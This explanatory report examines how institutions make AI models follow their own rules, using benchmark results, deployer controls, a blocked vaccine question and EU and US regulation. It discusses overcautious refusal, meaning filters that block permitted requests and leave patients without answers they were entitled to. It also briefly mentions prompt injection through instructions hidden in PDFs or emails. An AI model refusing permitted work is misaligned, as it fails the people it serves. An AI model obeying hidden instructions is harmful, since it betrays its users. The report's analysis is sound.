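Firmer wording made almost no difference to any of the five models. Examples helped Claude more than most of the others, and made Gemma worse at refusing adversarial requests. The filter caught nearly all plain forbidden requests for every model, but it also blocked most of the permitted requests that looked forbidden. In one request of this kind, someone whose colleague had collapsed with chest pain asked for the number of MediCarePlus's emergency cardiac unit.

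Most permitted requests would be plainer than that, so the first and third columns are a better guide to the drawbacks in everyday use. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gets 1,000 plain requests, of which 50 are forbidden.

- Without the filter, it mishandles 950 × 2.0% = 19 permitted requests and fails to refuse 50 × 77.9% = 39 forbidden ones.
- With the filter, it mishandles 950 × 6.7% = 64 permitted requests and fails to refuse 50 × 3.5% = 2 forbidden ones.

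The filter therefore stops 37 forbidden requests but leaves 45 more patients without an answer they were entitled to. By the grader's count, about one in seven unrefused answers to plain forbidden requests broke a rule, so without the filter those 37 requests might have produced only about five bad answers. A hospital could still reasonably choose the filter if those five answers concerned drug doses and the 45 patients could phone instead. A library probably shouldn't choose it to enforce a rule against recommending competitors' databases.

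Other filters make different mistakes. One based on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 85% of adversarial requests but let through only 28% of permitted requests that looked forbidden. One based on a small Gemma model let through 61% of those permitted requests but caught only 14% of adversarial ones.

Extra training gave a better balance between refusing forbidden requests and answering permitted ones. The researchers trained two small models on rule-abiding answers from seven of the organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telecom company. Correct refusals of adversarial requests rose from zero to 60% in one model and 62% in the other. Both models also got better at permitted requests that looked forbidden. One got worse at plain permitted requests, falling from 100% to 87%, a drop of only four requests out of 30. An institution can use this method only if it has a model it can train and someone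 who knows how.

#### Judging the request before the model sees it

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested only the filtering step, in which a model checks requests against an organisation's policies. An organisation might want a small model on its own computers to do this before a request goes to an outside provider, since the request could contain trade secrets or patients' details. The benchmark has nine policies for a technology company and 225 requests, about half of which break a policy. Many acceptable requests are easy to confuse with forbidden ones. For example, one policy bans access to a session's temporary files, but a request to store the user's own files temporarily is acceptable.

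A model was correct if it approved an acceptable request or named the policy that an unacceptable one broke. The best of six open models, gpt-oss-120B, was right 55% of the time. A filter that approved everything would have scored about 53%, and the tiny model that tied for second approved almost everything. The best model was more useful than its score suggests, because it named the broken policy for 56% of unacceptable requests, but it also wrongly flagged 46% of acceptable ones.

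None of the six was among the strongest models available, and Cisneros-Velarde chose difficult requests, so these results don't show how well a leading model would do. How a filter receives the rules also seems to affect how well it works. *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that one family of filters did much better when the relevant rule was picked out for it than when it had to search a whole policy. A hospital might get better results by checking each rule separately than by pasting its entire AI policy into a filter.

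### Why general safety training doesn't supply local rules

Developers train their models to refuse requests that would be harmful almost anywhere, such as requests for help with violence. Most of what an institution forbids would be fine elsewhere. For example, a carmaker may forbid its chatbot to compare two cars, even though the comparison would be helpful in a general chatbot. Developers also train models to be helpful, so a model has learned to answer such questions, and the institution has only a few lines in the system prompt to counter that training.

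The COMPASS results fit this explanation. Larger models were better at handling permitted requests but hardly any better at refusing adversarial ones. The two models with extra training followed the telecom company's rules far more often, even though their training had included none of those rules. They seem to have learned a general skill of obeying restrictions, which ordinary safety training hadn't given them.

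General safety measures can even work against a local rule, as when a provider's content filter blocked searches that libraries wanted to allow.

Models don't reliably follow their own developers' published rules either. Rhodes and Singer tested GPT-5.5 on firm rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 31.7% of tests, compared with 41.5% for the much older GPT-4o. These rates depend on the grader. In a related comparison, GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% across three grading models. The researchers also left out rules about prohibited content, because testing them would have meant asking for that content. Models probably follow those rules best, so their overall violation rates are likely lower.

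### Newer models and overlapping rules

The models tested in COMPASS date from 2025 or earlier. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on rules for 30 invented companies. The tests focused on requests that fall under several rules at once. For example, a food company's chatbot may describe its products but must not give personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to choose, the chatbot has to give the product information and leave out the advice.

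Five of the nine models also answered simpler requests that each involved one rule, and they made errors in only 2% to 4% of these. When the rules applied together, the error rates of all nine ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Most models had the greatest trouble when they had to ask for something, such as proof of identity, before answering.

The 2% to 4% isn't directly comparable with the COMPASS results, so the difference doesn't establish that newer models have nearly solved the problem of single rules. Liu and colleagues graded each answer on whether it contained what it should and left out what it shouldn't, and didn't generally require a refusal. Some of the improvement may be real, but we can't tell how much from these two tests.

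The researchers designed their questions to expose failures, so the higher figures aren't everyday error rates. When they used a simpler method to write questions from the same policies, two models made errors in 4% of cases, compared with 32% for the full method. GPT-5.5 wrote the candidate questions, which may have helped it come first. However, the automatic grader missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the models' actual error rates on these questions were probably higher than reported.

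Overlapping rules are common in real use. Of 1,000 real exchanges that people labelled, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others. Liu and colleagues also put 30 difficult questions to each of three public city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. The chatbots got 44 of the 90 answers wrong.

*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) covers 300 business policies and reports that models followed them much less well over several turns of adversarial conversation. If newer models do the same, the evidence above understates how hard it is to make a model follow an institution's rules in a long conversation. A hospital that tests its chatbot with single questions could miss a failure that appears only when a patient keeps asking.

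### The same conclusion for different reasons

When an institution wants a model to help make decisions, it may matter how the model reaches them. Weller and Barkett (2026) tested in *Whose Alignment?* whether models weigh the facts of a case as the institution does. They used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Each case had 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. From the pattern of decisions, they estimated how much weight the court gave each feature, then did the same for ten models that had judged the same cases.

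They compared the two sets of weights, **a** for the court and **b** for the model, with a measure called cosine similarity:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose there were only two features, and the court gave delay a weight of 3 and access to a lawyer a weight of 1. A model with weights of 1 and 3 would score (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. A model with weights of 6 and 2 would score 1, because only the proportions count.

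The models' scores ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4 mini, both from the same developer. Price and general benchmark results didn't predict which models would do well. When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, three of the lower-scoring models improved significantly, and GPT-5.4 nano rose by 0.91. For a task like this, writing down how the institution decides can evidently help a lot.

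It helped much less with 1,000 old decisions by a German lender on whether applicants were good credit risks. Five models started with scores close to zero or below, and none got above 0.21 in any version of the test. On a balanced set of 600 cases, their accuracy was between 44% and 54%, about as good as tossing a coin. But DeepSeek-V3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4 mini approved 68%, a difference that a lender comparing only their accuracy would have missed.

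The lender's past decisions had also given weight to applicants' sex and marital status, and to whether they were foreign workers. After the researchers described the lender's weights to the models, the models relied more on legitimate factors such as the applicant's current account, but not on sex, marital status or foreign-worker status. Four of the five models relied less on foreign-worker status, and the fifth relied on it as much as before.

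This could mean that training against discrimination worked even when the instructions worked against it. But the models did the task so poorly that they may just have been bad at adopting the lender's policy. Either way, an institution that asks a model to copy its past decisions should first check whether those decisions are worth copying. Otherwise, a hospital that has long given some patients less follow-up care could get a model that continues the practice.

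Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, which didn't match the weights Weller and Barkett inferred from the models' decisions. But their method can detect only the features that someone has coded, and it assumes that the effects of those features are additive.

### Clauses that resist a test

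Much of a typical framework can't become an instruction to a model. Rhodes and Singer asked which of their 1,003 obligations an AI system could keep or break in a single reply or action. About half qualified overall, but the share was 68% for developers' specifications, 25% for rules on financial firms' conduct and 16% for analytical guidance. The expert who checked a sample agreed with only half of the guidance obligations counted as qualifying, so the 16% may be too high.

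Library and hospital frameworks probably resemble the guidance more than the specifications, because most of their instructions are for people. For example, a chatbot cannot comply with a clause instructing a librarian to question a vendor about data storage.

*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) shows which of Australia's national AI ethics principles people turn into instructions for AI coding agents. The study searched 40,079 files that tell these agents how to work on software projects. Accountability appeared in 21% of the files, often as a rule that the agent must get a person's approval before it changes or deletes something. Human-centred values, which include respect for rights and autonomy, appeared in 1.2%, and human, social and environmental wellbeing in 0.6%.

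Fairness appeared in 5.6% of the files, but in a narrow form. Gao and colleagues read 93 of these files closely and found instructions about translation, disability access and plain language. None mentioned discrimination or bias. These are programmers' files, so a hospital's instructions might well differ. The study also didn't test whether the agents obeyed the instructions.

Dignity is hard to test because people disagree about what violates it, and an instruction to "respect dignity" gives little indication of what the model should do differently. A deployer can instead write rules about specific aspects of it. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) quotes a project that tells its agent to "avoid moral lectures or unsolicited opinions", a rule that a grader could check. But a chatbot that never lectures could still treat a frightened patient as a nuisance.

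Equity is another problem because it often depends on comparing answers. MediCarePlus's denylist forbids different care suggestions based on race, gender or age. A single answer can reveal an open stereotype, but to find a difference in treatment the company would have to send the same question many times, change only the patient's details and compare the replies. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable and when patients' needs justify one.

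The public good is the hardest to turn into instructions for a model. It includes whether a library should spend its money on a chatbot or another librarian, and who bears the environmental harm. A system prompt can't make a chatbot comply with the ALA's clause on carbon and water use, because the library follows or ignores that clause when it decides what to buy.

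## What can a deployer control, and what can it not?

An institution can control an AI product at several points, from the decision to buy it to the decision to switch it off. These controls differ in what they change, what they cost and how they fail. There are also parts of the system that the institution cannot control at all.

### Before signing

Declining a product is the most complete control a deployer has. A university that never buys proctoring software doesn't have to configure, monitor or defend it. But the deployer also loses the good that the product would have done. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody complains about a product that was never installed, such as an alarm in a hospital.

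Institutions that refuse AI often end up with it anyway, without buying it. Vendors add AI features to databases, catalogues and office software that institutions already use, and staff can open a chatbot on their own phones. The ALA therefore applies its guidance to embedded features and renewals as well as to separate products and first purchases.

An institution that buys a product usually gets a model, a cloud provider and a content filter along with it. Comparing products before buying can reveal large differences. Librarians found that competing search tools answered questions that Clarivate's assistant had blocked. Trying 50 questions on three products takes 10 hours at four minutes per answer. But the choice may be narrow. A hospital's record-system vendor may be the only one offering a tool that works inside the record, and two rival products may contain the same model with the same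 faults.

Four contract terms would help a deployer most:

- notice before the vendor changes the model, the system prompt or the filter
- access to the new version for testing before patients or readers get it
- logs that show which questions failed and which component stopped them
- the right to leave early, with the institution's data, if a change makes the product worse

A deployer needs money for legal fees and bargaining power to get these terms, and some of them conflict with other aims. For example, if a library asks for detailed logs of failed searches, the vendor has to keep a record of what people tried to read. The library could ask for error counts without the search text, but then it would struggle to find out which subjects the filter blocks.

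A vendor can refuse the terms or agree to ones it can't meet. Clarivate can't promise that Microsoft will never change its filter, but it could promise to pass on any warning it receives and let the library cancel. The right to test doesn't help if nobody at the institution has time to use it.

### Setting up the system

A hospital that builds its own chatbot on a cloud service can write the system prompt, set the filter's thresholds and limit the length of answers. Each change takes minutes, but finding out what else it altered takes longer. The COMPASS tests showed that written instructions are also unreliable.

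Limits on data and tools are firmer because ordinary software enforces them. If a library's chatbot has no connection to borrowing records, no cleverly worded question can make it reveal them. An assistant that can draft prescriptions but has no permission to send them can't send the wrong one. These limits also make the systems less useful, since the library's chatbot can't tell readers when their books are due.

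This control fails when somebody grants broad access for convenience, for example by connecting an assistant to a shared drive that turns out to contain staff records. It can also fail if the system both reads outside material and acts on it. ICML caught reviewers using language models because the models followed instructions hidden in PDFs. Someone could hide a more harmful instruction in an email that a hospital's assistant reads.

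An institution can also decide who may use a system and for what. A login can control who uses it, but usually not what they use it for. A nurse allowed to use it to summarise discharge letters can also ask it about a drug dose. The ALA advises libraries to restrict staff to tools the library has vetted and limit how they create accounts and handle data. This takes training and some patience from staff, and rules that are too strict may push them towards tools the library can't monitor.

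### Once people rely on it

Human review can stop a bad answer before it reaches anyone. The ALA asks libraries to specify who reviews AI output, what training they need, when they do it and whether they may reject it. It is easy to underestimate how long review takes. If a hospital's doctors check 500 drafted notes a day at two minutes each, together they spend almost 17 hours, which may use up much of the time the tool saved.

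Reviewers can also become too trusting. A cataloguer who checks a suggested subject heading, for example, starts from the suggestion rather than the book. The ALA points out that automation moves most of the decision-making to the end of a task, and calls this potentially "extremely detrimental" in work such as cataloguing.

Human review has made a difference in a pilot run by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The pilot uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Of every 100 requests, clinicians approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not, or 58%. These reversals don't prove that the AI was wrong, since it might have been designed to pass every doubtful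 case to a person. But without the review, those 22 patients could have been refused treatment that a clinician considered justified. The public knows this only because Medicare kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

Monitoring is supposed to show when a system has changed. The simplest method is to put the same set of questions to it every month and compare the answers. The ALA recommends reviewing AI search features after major vendor changes as well as on a schedule. A small set can miss a lot, however. Suppose a filter update blocks 2% of the questions people ask, and the library has a random sample of 50 such questions. The chance that the update blocks none of the 50 is

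0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the library would miss the change more than a third of the time. With 200 questions, the chance falls to about 2%. Asking the same 50 questions again wouldn't help, because the filter would probably treat them the same way.

A deployer can switch a system off in minutes if somebody has the authority and the old way of working still exists. A library that has closed its reference desk can't easily withdraw the chatbot that replaced it. Partly for this reason, the ALA wants libraries to keep enough expertise on staff to offer readers help from a person. An institution could test its readiness by working without the system for a day, which would be inconvenient but would show which tasks staff no longer know how to do.

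### What stays upstream

A deployer that buys a model can't change its training data or its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers) unless the vendor allows local training. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data can still adjust an alarm's threshold, restrict the alarm's use or buy a different product.

A deployer can adjust some filter settings. Azure's main filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and customers can set a threshold for each category, separately for questions and answers. Since February 2025, customers have also been able to choose a different filter configuration for each request, according to a reply in *updates to content filtering*. A hospital could try a looser setting on test questions while keeping the standard one for patients. Microsoft still defines each severity level, and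 some protections have no customer setting.

Microsoft can also change the filter itself without changing the service's version number. According to the same reply, Microsoft doesn't announce every update or publish a detailed change log. The developer who asked wanted to match his results to a timeline of changes because he feared another "stealth" update would bring the blocking back. The reply came from a volunteer, not Microsoft, but it is consistent with the developer's experience.

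Customers get more warning when a company retires a model. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft's documentation included the same commitment for finished models on Azure, and 30 days' notice before upgrades to preview versions. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw a preview of GPT-4.5 from its API.

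Sixty days' notice is short for an institution that tests replacement models carefully. Such testing is needed because a system prompt that worked on the old model may produce different answers from the new one. If a hospital's AI committee meets monthly, it might not discuss the notice for 30 days. Four weeks of testing would then leave two days to fix any problems.

When a new model version came out, Azure customers could take it as soon as it became the default, wait until the old version expired, or refuse automatic upgrades. Under the third option, the chatbot would stop working on the retirement date unless somebody had moved it to another model. A hospital might still prefer a chatbot that visibly fails to one that starts giving untested answers.

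All these notices go to the company that holds the cloud account. A library using Primo Research Assistant would have to rely on Clarivate to pass them on. As the table shows, much of what an institution can control depends on whether it buys a finished product or builds its own on a cloud service.

| | Model developer and cloud provider | Vendor | Deployer that buys a product | Deployer that builds its own |
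|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Developer decides | Can sometimes train the model further | Usually no control | Can sometimes train the model further |
| Model version | Decide when to retire it | Chooses it until then | Needs a contract term to get notice | Chooses it until then |
| Content filter | Cloud provider sets the range and the fixed parts | Chooses within the range | Can usually only complain | Chooses within the range |
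| System prompt | Write none for the product | Writes it | Usually no control | Writes it |
| Data and tools | Set technical limits | Builds the connections | Grants or withholds access | Builds and limits the connections |
| Users and purposes | Ban some uses | Adds licence terms | Decides within those terms | Decides within the provider's terms |
| Human review | No control | Designs the screen that reviewers see | Decides | Decides |
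| Switching off | Can withdraw the service | Can withdraw the product | Can stop at any time | Can stop at any time |

### A vaccine question that never reached the model

One blocked question shows how these controls work together. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a voice assistant that answers patients' questions about vaccination using government and public health material. The assistant could answer callers who asked whether vaccines were safe or contained poisons, but Azure returned an error when a caller had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked whether this was true.

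The filter had stopped the question before the model received it. The same thing happened on several health bots. A patient with a common worry got a fallback message instead of an answer that the service's own material could have provided. Some patients might take that to mean the health service was hiding something.

OpenAI, which supplied the model, couldn't have fixed this by improving the model, because the question never reached it. The team had already instructed the model in the system prompt to stay factual and refer people to health professionals, and a more careful prompt probably wouldn't have helped either.

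A moderator on Microsoft's support forum suggested simplifying the prompt, adding context and removing sensitive words from the data. This is reasonable advice for a programmer who writes the prompts, but it is less useful when patients supply the words over the phone.

The team should first read the full filter result, which normally identifies which category caused the block. None of Azure's four main categories obviously covers a question about vaccines and autism. The filter may have misclassified the mention of autism as hostility towards disabled people, or a separate protection against medical misinformation may have blocked the question. If an adjustable category caused the block, the team could loosen its threshold for this assistant, then check that the change hadn't let through anything worse. If a fixed protection caused it, the team would have to ask Microsoft.

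A volunteer moderator proposed rewriting the question as a neutral request for information about vaccine safety and autism claims before sending it to Azure. That could work, but the system would first have to recognise the question. If the team used another model on Azure to rewrite it, the filter could block that step too. Rewriting can also lose what the patient meant, for example if a parent is asking about a child who already has autism.

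The most dependable quick fix is a prepared answer. Clinicians would write two or three sentences on vaccines and autism, and the assistant would read them out whenever it detected the subject or the filter blocked a question about it. The health service controls this completely and can check every word. But it has to predict which subjects will need prepared answers, and each one it adds makes the assistant more like a recorded information line.

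Only Microsoft could fix the filter for everyone. The volunteer advised the team to save the blocked questions, times, model version and filter results, then open a support ticket describing the case as a false positive in correcting health misinformation. Neither forum reply reported a fix.

If the health service had bought the assistant from a vendor, it might not have been able to take most of these steps itself. Without a contract that gave it access to logs, it might never have learned why callers heard the fallback message.

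### Deployers' duties in Europe

European law gives deployers some duties that they can't pass to a vendor. The EU's AI Act is strictest about "high-risk" systems, which include many that affect people's education, work or access to public services. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for these systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the new deadlines apply to both providers and deployers.

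| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | February 2, 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | In force for most systems |
| High-risk uses, such as university admissions, hiring and eligibility for public benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

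Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the transparency duties still started in August 2026. Under the training duty, deployers used to have to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures that support it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could probably comply by running a short course, even if many nurses learned little from it.

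Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- make sure the data it feeds in suit the purpose, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it may pose a risk to health, safety or rights
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
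- tell workers before using such a system on them, and tell people when it helps to make certain decisions about them

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives public bodies two more duties. They may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's register but isn't. For many uses, they must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The public body must then send the results to the authorities. Private organisations that provide public services must do these assessments too.

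The ban on unregistered systems stops them by default, which few of the rules described earlier do. But a provider could keep some products out of the high-risk group by the way it describes their purpose. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to AI whose intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI intended only to assist users or make a service more efficient doesn't count.

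The amendment also allows deployers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It doesn't require them to look for bias, but a hospital could use this power to check whether an alarm misses more cases in one ethnic group.

#### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the much heavier duties of a provider, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. This happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially changes a high-risk system, or makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

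A change is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's purpose. A hospital probably stays a deployer if it adjusts an alarm's threshold as the vendor's instructions allow. But if it instructs a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then share the information the hospital needs, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such use.

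An institution that has its own system built and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start, even if the system isn't high-risk. A European health service with a vaccine assistant like Rota's would therefore have to make sure callers know they are talking to AI. More control over a system tends to bring more legal responsibility, which may discourage some institutions from making needed changes to a product.

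### The label on American hospital software

American law went furthest in requiring that hospitals be given information about the models they had bought, but the government is about to withdraw that requirement. It was a condition of a voluntary federal certificate for health-record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals used certified software, which meant few vendors could ignore the conditions.

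Since January 2025, a rule has required vendors of certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include who developed and paid for the tool, which patients it is intended for, what data it was trained on, its known limits, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. People in the field call this list a "model card" or compare it to a nutrition label. The rule didn't guarantee this information for models that a hospital bought from other companies.

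The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification, proposed dropping the label as part of a broad deregulation. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, and that ONC cited a lack of evidence that the label was clinically useful. In the final rule, ONC removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the label. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, so vendors still had to provide the label in early December.

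One of ONC's reasons for ending the label is that clinicians rarely opened it while treating patients. ONC also thought the cost discouraged investment, and it considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues more generally that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. The government expects the whole rule, including the end of the label, to save $1.55 billion.

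Most public comments opposed removing the label, and some pointed out that it was mainly for hospital purchasing and safety teams rather than busy clinicians. Those teams needed it before a tool went live, and could later use it to check whether the tool did what the vendor had promised. This is the better argument, because the label can be useful even if few clinicians read it.

Hospitals also rely partly on such information to comply with the discrimination rule, which requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use details such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The label had to disclose whether a tool used these details. From December 28, hospitals will no longer be guaranteed that information, but the rule will still apply to them.

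Besides changing disclosure requirements, the rule ends federal certification checks on how vendors manage risks and watch for drift, a change in a model's performance over time (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). A hospital can still ask vendors for all of this. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update.

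Large hospital systems may well get what they ask for, and vendors that have already written the labels have little reason to hide them. A small rural hospital might not know what to ask for. Under the federal rule, its staff had not needed to negotiate with vendors to get the labels.

### Running a model locally

An institution can regain some upstream control by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. No company can then retire the model or change it overnight, and patients' questions can stay on site. The institution also chooses the filter, so on such a system no cloud provider could have blocked the question about autism.

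The hardware is within reach of many universities and hospitals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 117 billion weights. Stored at roughly half a byte each, they take up

117 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 59 gigabytes

which fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes each, the same number of weights would need 234 gigabytes and at least three such processors. One processor of this kind costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a service that patients depend on needs a spare.

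Staff usually cost more than the hardware. They have to install security updates, keep the service running at weekends and replace the safety measures that the cloud provider used to supply. The filter that blocked a question about vaccines may also have caught messages from callers at risk of suicide, so a hospital that removes it has to build and test another way to identify those callers.

Running a model locally doesn't give a hospital control over the training data either. Developers of open-weight models often publish the weights without the data, so a hospital can test the model for bias but may not be able to trace its source. The hospital can train the model further on its own examples, which is one of the few methods that made small models follow an institution's rules much better. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, further training makes an institution the provider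 of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original, a threshold few hospitals will come near.

The ALA recommends considering open-source or community-governed tools when a library wants transparency and local control. It warns against assuming these tools are better for the environment. A library that runs its own underused server could easily use more energy per question than a busy data centre.

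Institutions can also share a local model. GWDG, a computing centre run jointly by the University of Göttingen and Germany's Max Planck Society, hosts open-weight models on its own machines and offers them as a chat service to researchers and universities. A university that uses the service gives up some control to GWDG, but GWDG answers to research institutions and has no advertising or shareholders.

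### Too few people to use the controls

Many institutions don't have the staff to use all these controls. A hospital with one IT manager can't run its own model, negotiate for logs and test every update, and judging by the hospital surveys, even large systems leave some of their AI untested. The ALA acknowledges that many school librarians work without dedicated administrative support. A long list of controls may do little for such institutions except make them responsible for failures they had no means to prevent.

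Joint purchasing can solve part of the problem. One consortium lawyer could write the 31 items of the American label into a contract for 40 hospitals, and one librarian could report a blocked subject for a whole state. The GovAI Coalition already shares contract terms. A consortium could also negotiate for notice of changes and run the first tests on each new version, which would spare its members most of the work when a vendor retires a model.

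Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, so even in a consortium, someone still has to test an alarm on each hospital's own records. The consortium can provide the method and perhaps a visiting data scientist. Its members also have to accept a common choice of product, which may suit the largest of them best.

The controls that need the fewest people are also among the strongest. A small library can leave a feature off, keep it away from readers' records, refuse contracts longer than a year and name one person who may switch it off. None of these requires understanding how the model works. Monitoring can also be modest, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the system is safe. A librarian who spends an hour a month on 50 questions would miss many small changes, but would probably notice if a tenth of the subjects readers ask about had stopped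 working, since the chance that all 50 questions would miss those subjects is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
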